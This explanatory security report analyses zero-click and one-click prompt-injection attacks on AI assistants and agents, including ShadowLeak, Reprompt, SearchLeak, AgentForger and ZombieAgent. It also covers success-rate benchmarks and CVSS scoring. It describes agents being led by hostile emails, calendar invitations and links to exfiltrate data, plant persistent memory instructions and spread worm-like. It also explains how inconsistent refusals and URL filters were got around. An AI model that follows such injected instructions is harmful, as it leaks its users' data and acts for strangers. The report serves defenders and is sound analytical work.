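The two attacks are much alike for the victim. iMessage processed FORCEDENTRY's files before it displayed the message, and Copilot could read Aim's email without the employee opening it. Beer and Groß write that even technically skilled targets would be unaware of a zero-click attack, and that the only sure way to prevent one is not to use a device.

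Both attacks also arrive through channels that people keep open on purpose. *Exploit archaeology* (O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, 2022) describes how attackers send zero-click exploits to phones anywhere in the world through cloud messaging services such as iMessage. The attacker needs only a phone number or an email address, without access to the victim's network or a compromised website. Many people give out their contact details freely so that strangers, such as customers or journalists' sources, can reach them.

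## Does zero-click mean that the user does nothing?

Usually it does not. In the best-known attacks on AI assistants that carry the label, the victim asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the day's email, and the assistant comes across the attacker's text while doing it. FORCEDENTRY, the iPhone exploit, needed no request at all. The label therefore covers different situations, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by the trigger, the event that makes the AI system process the attacker's content:

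- An unattended attack starts when an agent runs on a schedule or reacts to a new message. Nobody has to ask for anything.
- A request-triggered attack starts when the user gives the assistant a routine task and the assistant meets the hostile content along the way.
- A click-triggered attack starts when the user follows a link or uploads a file that the attacker prepared. These are one-click attacks.

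Six attacks from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to sort this way. Five were described by the companies that found them: Radware's *ShadowLeak*, Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, Varonis' *Reprompt* and *SearchLeak* (2026), and Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). The sixth, a flaw in Google's assistant Gemini, comes from a Miggo Security report that The Hacker News covered.

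| Attack | Finder | Product | Made public | Trigger | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | Radware | ChatGPT Deep Research, connected to Gmail | September 2025 | Request to research the inbox | Personal details from an email reached the attacker's server | OpenAI fixed it in early August 2025 |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Miggo Security | Google Gemini and Google Calendar | January 2026 | Question about the user's schedule | A summary of private meetings appeared in an event the attacker could often read | Google mitigated it before publication |
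| PleaseFix | Zenity Labs | Perplexity's Comet browser | March 2026 | Request to accept a meeting | Contents of local files reached the attacker's site | Perplexity barred the agent from local files in February 2026 |
| Reprompt | Varonis | Microsoft Copilot Personal | January 2026 | Click on a link | Personal details and chat history reached the attacker's server | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 |
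| SearchLeak | Varonis | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | June 2026 | Click on a link | An email's subject line reached the attacker's server | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers |
| AgentForger | Zenity | ChatGPT Workspace Agents | July 2026 | Click on a link | An agent under the attacker's control ran with an employee's access | OpenAI removed the link parameter in June 2026 |

### Unattended attacks

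None of the six attacks began without the user doing something, and neither did EchoLeak, which began only when an employee asked a question. Going by its publicity, ShadowLeak is the most likely exception, but one of the steps in Radware's own account is to wait for the user to give the agent a task. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* reports that the victim did not have to click, open or even view anything, and quotes Radware as calling it "the quintessential zero-click attack". In Radware's test, the user had asked ChatGPT to run Deep Research, a mode that spends five to 30 minutes searching the web and any connected accounts.

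AgentForger comes closer, though only in its second stage. A click created the agent, which then checked the attacker's inbox for new orders every five minutes, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*. The employee had nothing more to do. However, the agent was the attacker's own, so AgentForger doesn't show whether a stranger's message could take over a scheduled agent that a company already runs.

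Unattended attacks are not necessarily difficult just because there is no example here. The attacker's text ends up in the model's prompt whether a person or a timer starts the process. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* mentions answering customer emails as a typical job for an agent, and an agent that answers each email on arrival would read a hostile one with nobody present. Still, these cases give the least support to the strictest sense of zero-click, the one that fits phone exploits.

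### Attacks that wait for a routine request

Radware tested Deep Research with access to a Gmail account and the web. The attacker's email looked like a message about a company restructuring, and its formatting could hide the instructions for the agent. Nothing happened until the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent then read the attacker's email and a genuine one from the personnel department, and sent the employee's name and address to the attacker's server.

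At first, the agent refused direct requests to send personal data to an outside address and treated the address as suspicious. But its refusals were inconsistent, so the researchers could keep rewording the email until it worked. A hard limit on which addresses the agent could open might have stopped them. ChatGPT limited the addresses from which it would load images, but Radware found no comparable limit on those the agent could open. The final version of the email worked every time in repeated tests, although Radware doesn't say how many it ran. A shorter advisory, Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simpler version worked roughly half the time.

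The victim's employer had little chance of seeing the ShadowLeak theft, because the agent sent the data directly from OpenAI's servers and nothing appeared on the user's screen. EchoLeak's outgoing request, by contrast, started in the employee's browser. Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

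The Gemini attack didn't need an outside server. The attacker sent the user a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini a question such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini read the invitation along with the user's other calendar entries. It then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless reply. Miggo told The Hacker News that many companies' calendar settings made the new event visible to the attacker.

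Google's defences for detecting malicious prompts failed because the instructions looked plausible on their own, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). People ask Gemini to summarise meetings and create events, and these actions became harmful only when Gemini did them for a stranger. The data left through an ordinary calendar event, which a developer who blocks only links and images would miss. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News on a related finding, warns that any field, log or file that a model can write to may become a way to get data out.

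PleaseFix is Zenity's name for a family of flaws in agentic browsers, web browsers with a built-in agent that can open pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In the best-documented case, the user asked the Comet browser to accept an invitation to what looked like a job interview. The agent read text that the user was unlikely to see, which sent it to the attacker's website. Instructions there led it to open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. Zenity Labs calls this "intent collision", meaning that the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. Comet warned the user only after the data had gone in one version of the attack, and gave no warning in another version that ran in the background.

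Any browser can display files stored on the computer. This is normally safe because only the user can ask for them, but Comet's agent could also open them whenever a task seemed to require it. Perplexity's fix uses ordinary code, rather than the model's judgment, to stop the agent from opening local files, whatever the prompt contains. The user can still open them in Comet.

Perplexity needed two attempts to fix this flaw. Zenity Labs reported it on 22 October 2025. On 23 January 2026, Zenity received a patch to test, and four days later it told Perplexity that the agent could still browse the files through a different form of address. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. The first patch had the same kind of gap as the link filter in EchoLeak.

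The boundary protects local files but doesn't stop Comet from following instructions in an invitation. Perplexity also made the agent ask for confirmation more often before sensitive actions, which Zenity considers a useful but softer protection. A second PleaseFix attack targeted the password manager 1Password. If the user's vault was unlocked, the agent could take passwords from it or help the attacker take over the whole account. The Decoder reported that both companies had shipped fixes, but that some were opt-in, which left the default configuration exposed.

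### Attacks that need a click

Reprompt, SearchLeak and AgentForger all began with a link to a genuine Microsoft or ChatGPT address. Many AI products let a link include a prompt, which the page fills in and runs as soon as it opens. This saves the user typing, but it also lets whoever writes the link choose the prompt.

The attacker's prompt therefore arrives where the user's request should be, so even a model that could perfectly separate its user's instructions from retrieved text would follow it. The weakness at this point is in the web page, which treats a click as if the user had typed and approved the prompt.

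Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. After the click, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in the user's signed-in session. Microsoft's safeguard against sending out personal data covered only the first web request, and Varonis found that later ones got through. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions based on the data it had just received, for example asking about the user's location and then about their last conversation. The theft continued even if the user closed the chat.

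Varonis found the same way into Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. This attack, SearchLeak, also relied on two older kinds of web flaw. Microsoft's software made dangerous formatting in Copilot's answers harmless only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested an image before the protection took effect. The page's content security policy would have blocked an image from the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Microsoft's search engine Bing, which fetched the attacker's address for the browser.

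Varonis demonstrated that the attack could steal an email's subject line, which sometimes contains a security code for signing in to another service. An attacker could also have asked for meeting details or any company file the employee could search. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft says it has no evidence of malicious use. The article attributes SearchLeak's medium CVSS score of 6.5 to the required click.

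SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which became public a year after EchoLeak, is a separate flaw with a separate fix. The two are easy to confuse because both affected Copilot's business version and moved data out through an image and a trusted Microsoft service. An EchoLeak attack arrived in an email, whereas a SearchLeak attack arrived in a link. An employee could have avoided SearchLeak by not clicking, so advice about one can be wrong for the other.

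In AgentForger, Zenity found that a single link could, without any confirmation, build, authorise and deploy an agent through ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, a feature that lets employees build agents for their company. The new agent had the employee's access and its approval steps were switched off, so an attacker could do more than steal data from one session. SecurityWeek describes the flaw as a tailored form of cross-site request forgery, a well-known web attack that makes a signed-in user's browser send a command the user didn't choose to send.

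OpenAI fixed AgentForger by removing the risky part of the link, and TechRadar reports that nobody detected any abuse. The security vendor Aviatrix, citing Zenity, dates the fix to 8 June 2026, more than six weeks before the disclosure. This kind of fix can close the attack route completely, because an agent builder still works if links can't configure it. The vendor of an email assistant can't block the route in the same way, because the product has to read email.

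### Does a routine request count as interaction?

Companies that call request-triggered attacks zero-click have a reasonable argument. The user never interacts with the hostile content and has no way to recognise it. The user would have made the request anyway, so the attacker can wait for it instead of having to persuade anyone. Phone exploits also depend on some ordinary use, since the target has to own a phone and leave messaging on, but nobody counts that as interaction.

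The objection is that the attack still depends on something the user does. An employee who never asks Copilot or Gemini a question is safe from it, whereas an iPhone's owner could be hacked while asleep. Varonis comes close to making this point when it calls Reprompt fundamentally different from EchoLeak, partly because Reprompt requires no prompt from the user. Varonis evidently counts a routine request as user interaction, but it also had a motive to do so, since the comparison makes Reprompt, its own one-click attack, look more serious.

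Security vendors also benefit from the stronger label. In its announcement of PleaseFix, Zenity (2026) states that the attack begins when a user asks the agent to perform a routine task, but claims in the next sentence that no prompts or user interaction are required. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* repeated both statements almost word for word. Zenity sells a security platform for AI agents, and Radware ends its account of ShadowLeak by inviting readers to try its own. This is a reason to check the steps of an attack rather than rely on the headline, but not to doubt that the flaws existed. Google confirmed Miggo's findings, and Perplexity reproduced Zenity's attack and classified it as critical.

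The label "zero-click" also fits some request-triggered attacks better than others. It is a fair description of ShadowLeak and the Gemini case, where the user's request had nothing to do with the attacker's message. It is doubtful for the Comet case because the user asked the agent to accept the attacker's own invitation, which is a kind of approval even if the user hadn't seen all of the text. All three attacks needed a request from the user, so it is wrong to claim that they required no user interaction.

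### Why training helps only against clicks

Security training teaches people to stop when they notice something suspicious. Radware points out that this assumes people have a chance to pause, inspect and refuse, and that ShadowLeak removes that chance. An employee who asks for a summary of the inbox is using the product as intended, and the request looks the same whether or not one of the emails is malicious. In an unattended attack, no one is present to notice anything suspicious. The Comet case is a partial exception because a wary user might have declined a stranger's invitation, but people who hold interviews accept many such invitations for work.

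Training can prevent click-triggered attacks, though it works less well than against ordinary phishing. People often learn to check which website a link leads to, but the links in these attacks led to the real site. Varonis advises users to be suspicious of links to Microsoft 365 that contain long, encoded text. United Nations University, in advice written after Varonis disclosed another Copilot attack in August 2026, tells users to read the prompt before it runs whenever possible. Users could not do this with Reprompt, because Copilot ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Varonis also recommends closing the session if an AI tool behaves unexpectedly, which is sensible in general but would not have stopped Reprompt either.

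Measures that work even if nobody notices the attack are more widely useful. United Nations University suggests disconnecting apps that the assistant doesn't need, which limits the possible loss however the attack is triggered. Radware recommends giving an assistant separate permissions for reading and for acting, so a tool that summarises email can't also open web addresses.

The trigger also determines what an organisation can do while it waits for a fix. If the attack needs a user to make a routine request, telling staff to stop using the assistant will stop it, even though they could never have spotted the hostile message. If the attack works unattended, that instruction won't help, and administrators have to find and switch off each agent that runs by itself.

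## How much harm can they do, and how often do they succeed?

The harm an injection can do depends mainly on what the hijacked agent can read, do and remember. Success rates depend heavily on the test. In late 2026, one set of ready-made attacks compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon about 2% of the time, while an attacker that could adapt to the model succeeded in 34% of scenarios. Criminals have begun planting injections on websites, but there is hardly any public evidence that anyone has lost money or data as a result.

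### What determines the harm

The harm an attack can do depends mostly on what data the agent can read, what actions it can take, whether it keeps memory between sessions, and whether it can pass the attack on. ZombieAgent, a group of flaws in ChatGPT, involved all four. Radware, the company that found ShadowLeak, reported the flaws to OpenAI on 26 September 2025. OpenAI fixed them on 16 December, almost twelve weeks later, and Radware (2026) announced them on 8 January.

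Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that users can connect ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. The researchers' email took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, so the attack was request-triggered. ChatGPT then sent personal data to an outside server. The data could come from the connected services, earlier chats or the notes ChatGPT stores about its user. Connecting another service therefore lets an attacker steal more with one email, and it may give outsiders another place to leave instructions.

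OpenAI had already tried to stop such thefts by preventing ChatGPT from adding data to a web address. Radware got around this rule because ChatGPT could still open addresses that the attacker supplied.

An agent that can change records can do harm without leaking any data. In another demonstration, Radware altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led ChatGPT to give misleading and harmful medical advice. An agent with permission to make payments or delete files could cause a loss in a single step. Willison's lethal trifecta doesn't cover this risk.

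Memory lets an attack persist across chats. Radware planted two standing instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and both stayed in force when the user opened a new chat. One made ChatGPT carry out the attacker's orders before answering any message, and the other made it save whatever sensitive information the user shared. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connected service, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and the service afterwards.

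The user had to share a malicious file with ChatGPT once for Radware to plant the instructions. This part of the attack was therefore not zero-click, although Radware described ZombieAgent as a whole that way in its announcement.

The last demonstration showed how an attack could spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same malicious message to each address. Defenders could have interrupted the spread by blocking that server. Morris II, a 2024 research worm that Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi tested on email assistants in a laboratory, needed no such server. An assistant copied the malicious text into its own outgoing mail, and the next assistant to read that mail could do the same.

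### A simple model of reach

A short formula helps to show how these attacks scale:

expected compromises = recipients × share whose agent reads the content × attack success rate

For an attack that needs a click, there is one more factor, the share of people who click.

Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people, 30% of them have an agent that reads the email, and the injection works 1% of the time. The expected number of compromises is 10,000 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 30. If the attack also needs a click and 5% of people click, the number falls to 1.5. These inputs are illustrative, and the formula doesn't account for how much each compromised agent can reach.

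In this example, removing the click multiplies the number of victims by 20 if everything else stays the same, which it often doesn't. In a click-triggered attack such as Reprompt, the link puts the attacker's text where the user's request should be, so the model is much more likely to follow it. If the model followed it half the time, the attack would compromise 10,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 75 agents, more than the zero-click email.

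A worm grows only if each compromised mailbox leads to more than one new compromise, and the same inputs can be used to estimate roughly when that would happen. At 30% and 1%, each mailbox would have to supply more than 333 new addresses. Radware reports a 100% success rate for an improved version of its attack but does not say how many times it ran the test. If 100% replaces the 1%, four new addresses per mailbox would be enough. Radware's announcement warns of a "worm-like attack campaign inside organizations," which these estimates make plausible for a well-tested attack but much less so for an average one. Colleagues' address books also overlap, so any such worm would soon run out of new people to reach.

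The number of agents compromised in any one attack may be far from the expected value of 30. Many recipients may use the same product, with the same model and filters, so one email may work on nearly all of them or on none. An attack with a 1% chance of compromising all 3,000 agents that read the email, and a 99% chance of compromising none, also has an expected value of 30, but a security team would need to prepare for it quite differently than for an attack that compromises about 30 agents each time.

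### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who wants one particular person's data can send more than one email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so real attempts are not independent. The clearest example is in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The attacker succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes occurred in one scenario, whereas successes spread at random would have occurred in about nine.

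Extrapolating from the success rate of a single attempt can exaggerate how often repeated attempts succeed. If attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 were independent, the 4.7% success rate for a single attempt would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives measured rates of 33.6% and 63%.

However, an attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this kind of attacker at Google DeepMind. It broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. At a constant rate, it would have succeeded in about 26 within 320. The higher number suggests that the attacker was learning, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be chance.

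Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a red team (people or programs that attack a system to test it) finds more successful attacks, they may be one attack repeated many times. He reports that training agents on more of these examples left them easier to hijack.

### Success rates measured in 2026

A success rate means little without the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards that were active. Much of the recent data comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in which people try to break AI models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, with attack success rates from 0.5% for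 Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gray Swan reuses attacks from its contests to test newer models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes results for each model and keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results, which the table compares with the more recent tests by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

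| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest attacks, Anthropic, July 2026 | 1,130 attacks that had worked well across models, with no adaptation | Up to 15 | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| Coding, Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated attacker that had practised on older models | 200 | Claude Opus 5: 13 of 40 scenarios, or 4 with safeguards |
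| Web browsing, Anthropic, July 2026 | Professional red-teamers | 10 | Claude Opus 5: 11 of 129 scenarios, or none with safeguards |
| Simulated tool use, Kurakin and colleagues, November 2026 | AI agents that adapted to the target | Up to 320 | Gemini 4 Argon: 34 of 100 scenarios; three open-weight models: 99 each |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker, iAfrica, December 2026 | Attacks from Gray Swan's contests | Up to 15 | Gemini 4 Argon: 2.3%; Nemotron 3.5 Super VL: 94.3% |

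The choice of model makes a large difference. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst in both of the tests that included them. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% from Gray Swan's tracker for another open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An organisation that runs such a model on its own servers also has to provide any safeguards around it.

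Newer models are often much harder to attack. In Anthropic's coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. In its contest-attack test, it tested Claude without safeguards but used the other companies' public services, which may have had them. This difference should have favoured the competitors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

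Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI measured 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The lower figure is the relevant one for zero-click attacks, which arrive through the content an agent reads. But Cross doesn't give the number of attempts behind the 97.13%, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table.

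#### The same model in different tests

A model that resists injections in one kind of work may not resist them in another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 followed 0.45% of the injections in the coding test but 29.7% of those in the browsing test, both without safeguards. VentureBeat reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

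How often injections succeed also depends on the attacker's goal. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections against models that generate compliance documents. Claude Sonnet 5 followed only 2% of the injections designed to leak data, but 10.7% on average across all types. A company that tested only for data theft would have thought the model safer than it was. Three small open-weight models followed between 84% and 90% on average.

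The two results for Gemini 4 Argon also differ widely. Gray Swan's test used existing attacks and at most 15 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues allowed 320 attempts and used Argon itself as the attacker, running as a group of agents that shared what they learned. When they used weaker Gemini models as attackers, no attack succeeded in any scenario in the first 150 attempts. A good result against today's attackers may not last, since attackers will also get better models.

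The 34% figure may overstate the danger to ordinary users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as making an agent record health data when the user had asked it to book a tutor. A model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse to steal data. The researchers chose such goals to measure whether a model ignores a stranger's instructions even when it has no other reason to refuse. They also point out that an attacker can build a harmful action from steps that each look harmless.

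With Google's outside defences switched on, a different version of the attacker broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the defences helped.

#### How much safeguards help

Anthropic's results suggest that safeguards outside the model can help a lot. Its browsing test used a setting called auto mode, which checks both incoming content and outgoing actions. Attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 either, but the older Opus 4.8 was still compromised in one scenario.

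*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) gives a reason not to take a measured success rate of zero literally. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test auto mode in its programming tool Claude Code, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. Johann Rehberger, who had previously found several data-theft flaws, then designed an attack specifically for the product and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. Even if the 720 runs were independent, they could only rule out a success rate above about 0.4%, and only for the kinds of attack tested.

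Contests against finished products may give more realistic numbers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is running a three-week contest of this kind, with prizes for injections that work on agent software that companies use.

#### Which rate to use

The success rate of a single attempt matters most for a mass email, since the attacker sends the text once and may get no feedback. In Anthropic's test with attacks from a contest, single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the email goes to 10,000 people and 30% of their agents read it, those rates imply about 6 and 93 compromises, respectively. These attacks had already worked well against several models, so an unskilled attacker would probably do worse.

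A skilled attacker could succeed far more often by testing the attack beforehand, as Radware did with ShadowLeak until the email worked every time. A benchmark averages over many attacks and tasks, whereas a researcher reports the best attack found against one product. If an attacker could test on a private copy of the same product and then send the finished text to strangers, the success rate might be close to 100%, and the same email could compromise almost 3,000 agents. The actual rate would probably be lower because other people's mailboxes contain different messages and the vendor may notice the attack.

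### Attempts by criminals and confirmed losses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two groups of malicious websites aimed at AI agents. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Hidden text told agents they needed to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The attacker had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites.

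Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, and tested it with 26 models. Two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models made the payment. The company used no real money and gave the agent no spending limit, so the test measured whether a model would pay when nothing else stopped it. Requiring approval for each payment would have protected even the agents running those four models.

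The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell AI systems to treat the fake site as the real one. When Zscaler gave the 26 models the genuine site for comparison, none mistook the fake for it. Under less favourable conditions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each made that mistake once. SC Media calls the impersonation unsuccessful, which is fair when a model has the genuine site for comparison, but an agent searching the web may not have it.

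Several other companies have found injections outside research labs:

- Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents* in March 2026. VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that the team's own monitoring data confirmed active abuse and that it documented 22 techniques.
- Researchers at Forcepoint found injections on live websites, according to Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* counts ten, with aims that included fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services.
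- Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) reports that in March its analysts found programs containing hidden text meant to mislead the AI system that checks code for abuse.

These reports are good evidence that people are attempting these attacks, but much weaker evidence that the attacks succeed. Zscaler does not identify any agent that paid outside its own tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests the payments may have come from earlier attacks. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) says the campaigns catch people as well as agents. The fake documentation did show its payment options to human visitors, but Zscaler does not identify a human victim either.

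Claims of actual losses need checking against the original research. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. Radware's account describes only demonstrations and names no victims, so the summary may describe the researchers' tests as real incidents.

A sceptic can argue that the danger is still mostly potential. Researchers, not criminals, found the best-known product flaws, vendors fixed them, and nobody has publicly confirmed a victim of EchoLeak, SearchLeak or AgentForger. Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone will notice. Criminals may have little reason to bother while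 ordinary phishing works. The website with the $3 licence tried to charge people as well as agents, which suggests its owner was not relying on agents for income.

The argument is stronger for mass fraud than for targeted theft. If large numbers of agents were paying criminals, account holders and banks would probably notice, even if each payment was small. The theft of one company's emails could easily go unnoticed, because the victim may see nothing unusual and much of the evidence is on the provider's servers. FORCEDENTRY had apparently been in use for about seven months before Citizen Lab identified it, and in that case the investigators had a backup of the victim's phone to examine.

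## How does CVSS score a zero-click AI flaw?

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (Critical) under CVSS version 3.1. It rated the attack as low in complexity and requiring no user interaction. Both ratings are open to dispute, and changing both lowers the score to 6.9 (Medium). Version 4.0, published in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), defines these terms more precisely. EchoLeak probably scores lower than 9.3 under those definitions, mainly because the attack worked only after an employee asked Copilot a question.

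### What the base metrics describe

A base score describes the properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across organisations. An analyst, often at the company that makes the product, chooses a value for each of several metrics, and a formula converts these values into a score. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS data to give the vector as well as the score, so others can see how the analyst arrived at it.

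FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case for the harm and an attacker who already knows everything about the flaw. The score therefore reflects how hard the attack is for someone with that knowledge, so the three months Aim's team spent learning how Copilot worked do not affect it.

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. Every value has a fixed numerical weight except the two values of Scope, which determine the formula used.

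| Metric | What it describes | Values and weights | Microsoft's value for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How near the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 | Low |
| Privileges Required (PR) | The access an attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 | None |
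| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 | None |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm extends beyond the component that has the flaw | Unchanged, Changed | Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | Loss of secrecy | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | High |
| Integrity (I) | Unauthorised changes to data | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | Low |
| Availability (A) | Loss of service | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 | None |

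If Scope is Changed, the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50, but this doesn't affect EchoLeak.

Microsoft's vector abbreviates these values as AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, for how the attack works, and S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N, for the harm it does. Three of them, AV:N, PR:N and A:N, are easy to accept because the attacker could send the email from anywhere on the internet, needed no account at the victim's organisation, and did not stop Copilot from working.

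Confidentiality is rated High even though the attacker could take only what was in Copilot's context, because CVSS allows High for a partial loss if the disclosed information has a direct, serious impact. High is a better choice than Low here because the injected text could make the model pick out the most sensitive material in its context, and in a reasonable worst case the employee would be asking about something like a planned merger. An analyst could still argue for Low, which covers cases where the attacker can't control what information they get, because the employee's question determined which documents Copilot retrieved. That would reduce the score to 7.2.

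### Calculating the 9.3

The CVSS v3.1 formula calculates one score for how easy a flaw is to exploit and another for how much harm it does, then combines the two. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes the formula in *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

1. **Exploitability** is a constant multiplied by the weights of the first four metrics in the table:
   8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
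2. **Combined loss** brings together the three kinds of harm:
   1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 × 1 = 0.6568
3. **Impact**, when Scope is Changed, depends on the combined loss:
   7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.721 − 0.004 = 4.717
4. **The base score**, when Scope is Changed, is 1.08 times the sum of exploitability and impact, with a maximum of 10:
   1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.293

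Version 3.1 always rounds up to one decimal place, so the result is 9.3.

EchoLeak's exploitability of 3.887 is the highest the formula allows, because Microsoft chose the most severe value for all four metrics. The formula multiplies the metrics' weights, so changing one value can lower exploitability substantially. Changing User Interaction to Required lowers it by 27%, and changing Attack Complexity to High lowers it by 43%.

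### How the same flaw also scores 8.1

FIRST divides the CVSS 3.1 metrics into three groups: Base, Temporal and Environmental. The Temporal metrics describe circumstances that can change after someone finds a flaw, such as whether a fix exists. The Environmental metrics adjust the score for a particular organisation.

Microsoft's full vector, which Enginsight's vulnerability database reproduces, ends with three temporal values, E:U/RL:O/RC:C. They mean that no one has proven an exploit, that an official fix exists, and that the vendor or another reliable source has confirmed the flaw. Their weights are 0.91, 0.95 and 1, and the formula multiplies the base score by all three:

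9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1 = 8.04

Rounding up gives 8.1, which is High rather than Critical. Microsoft gave the same base and temporal values to a later Copilot flaw that let attackers obtain information. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) also lists a temporal score of 8.1 for that flaw.

"Unproven" is a questionable description of EchoLeak. In version 3.1, it means that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is only theoretical. Aim Labs had a working attack, but Microsoft's advisory listed the flaw as not publicly disclosed. If an analyst counted Aim's work as a proof of concept, the weight would rise from 0.91 to 0.94 and the temporal score to 8.4, but the severity rating would still be High.

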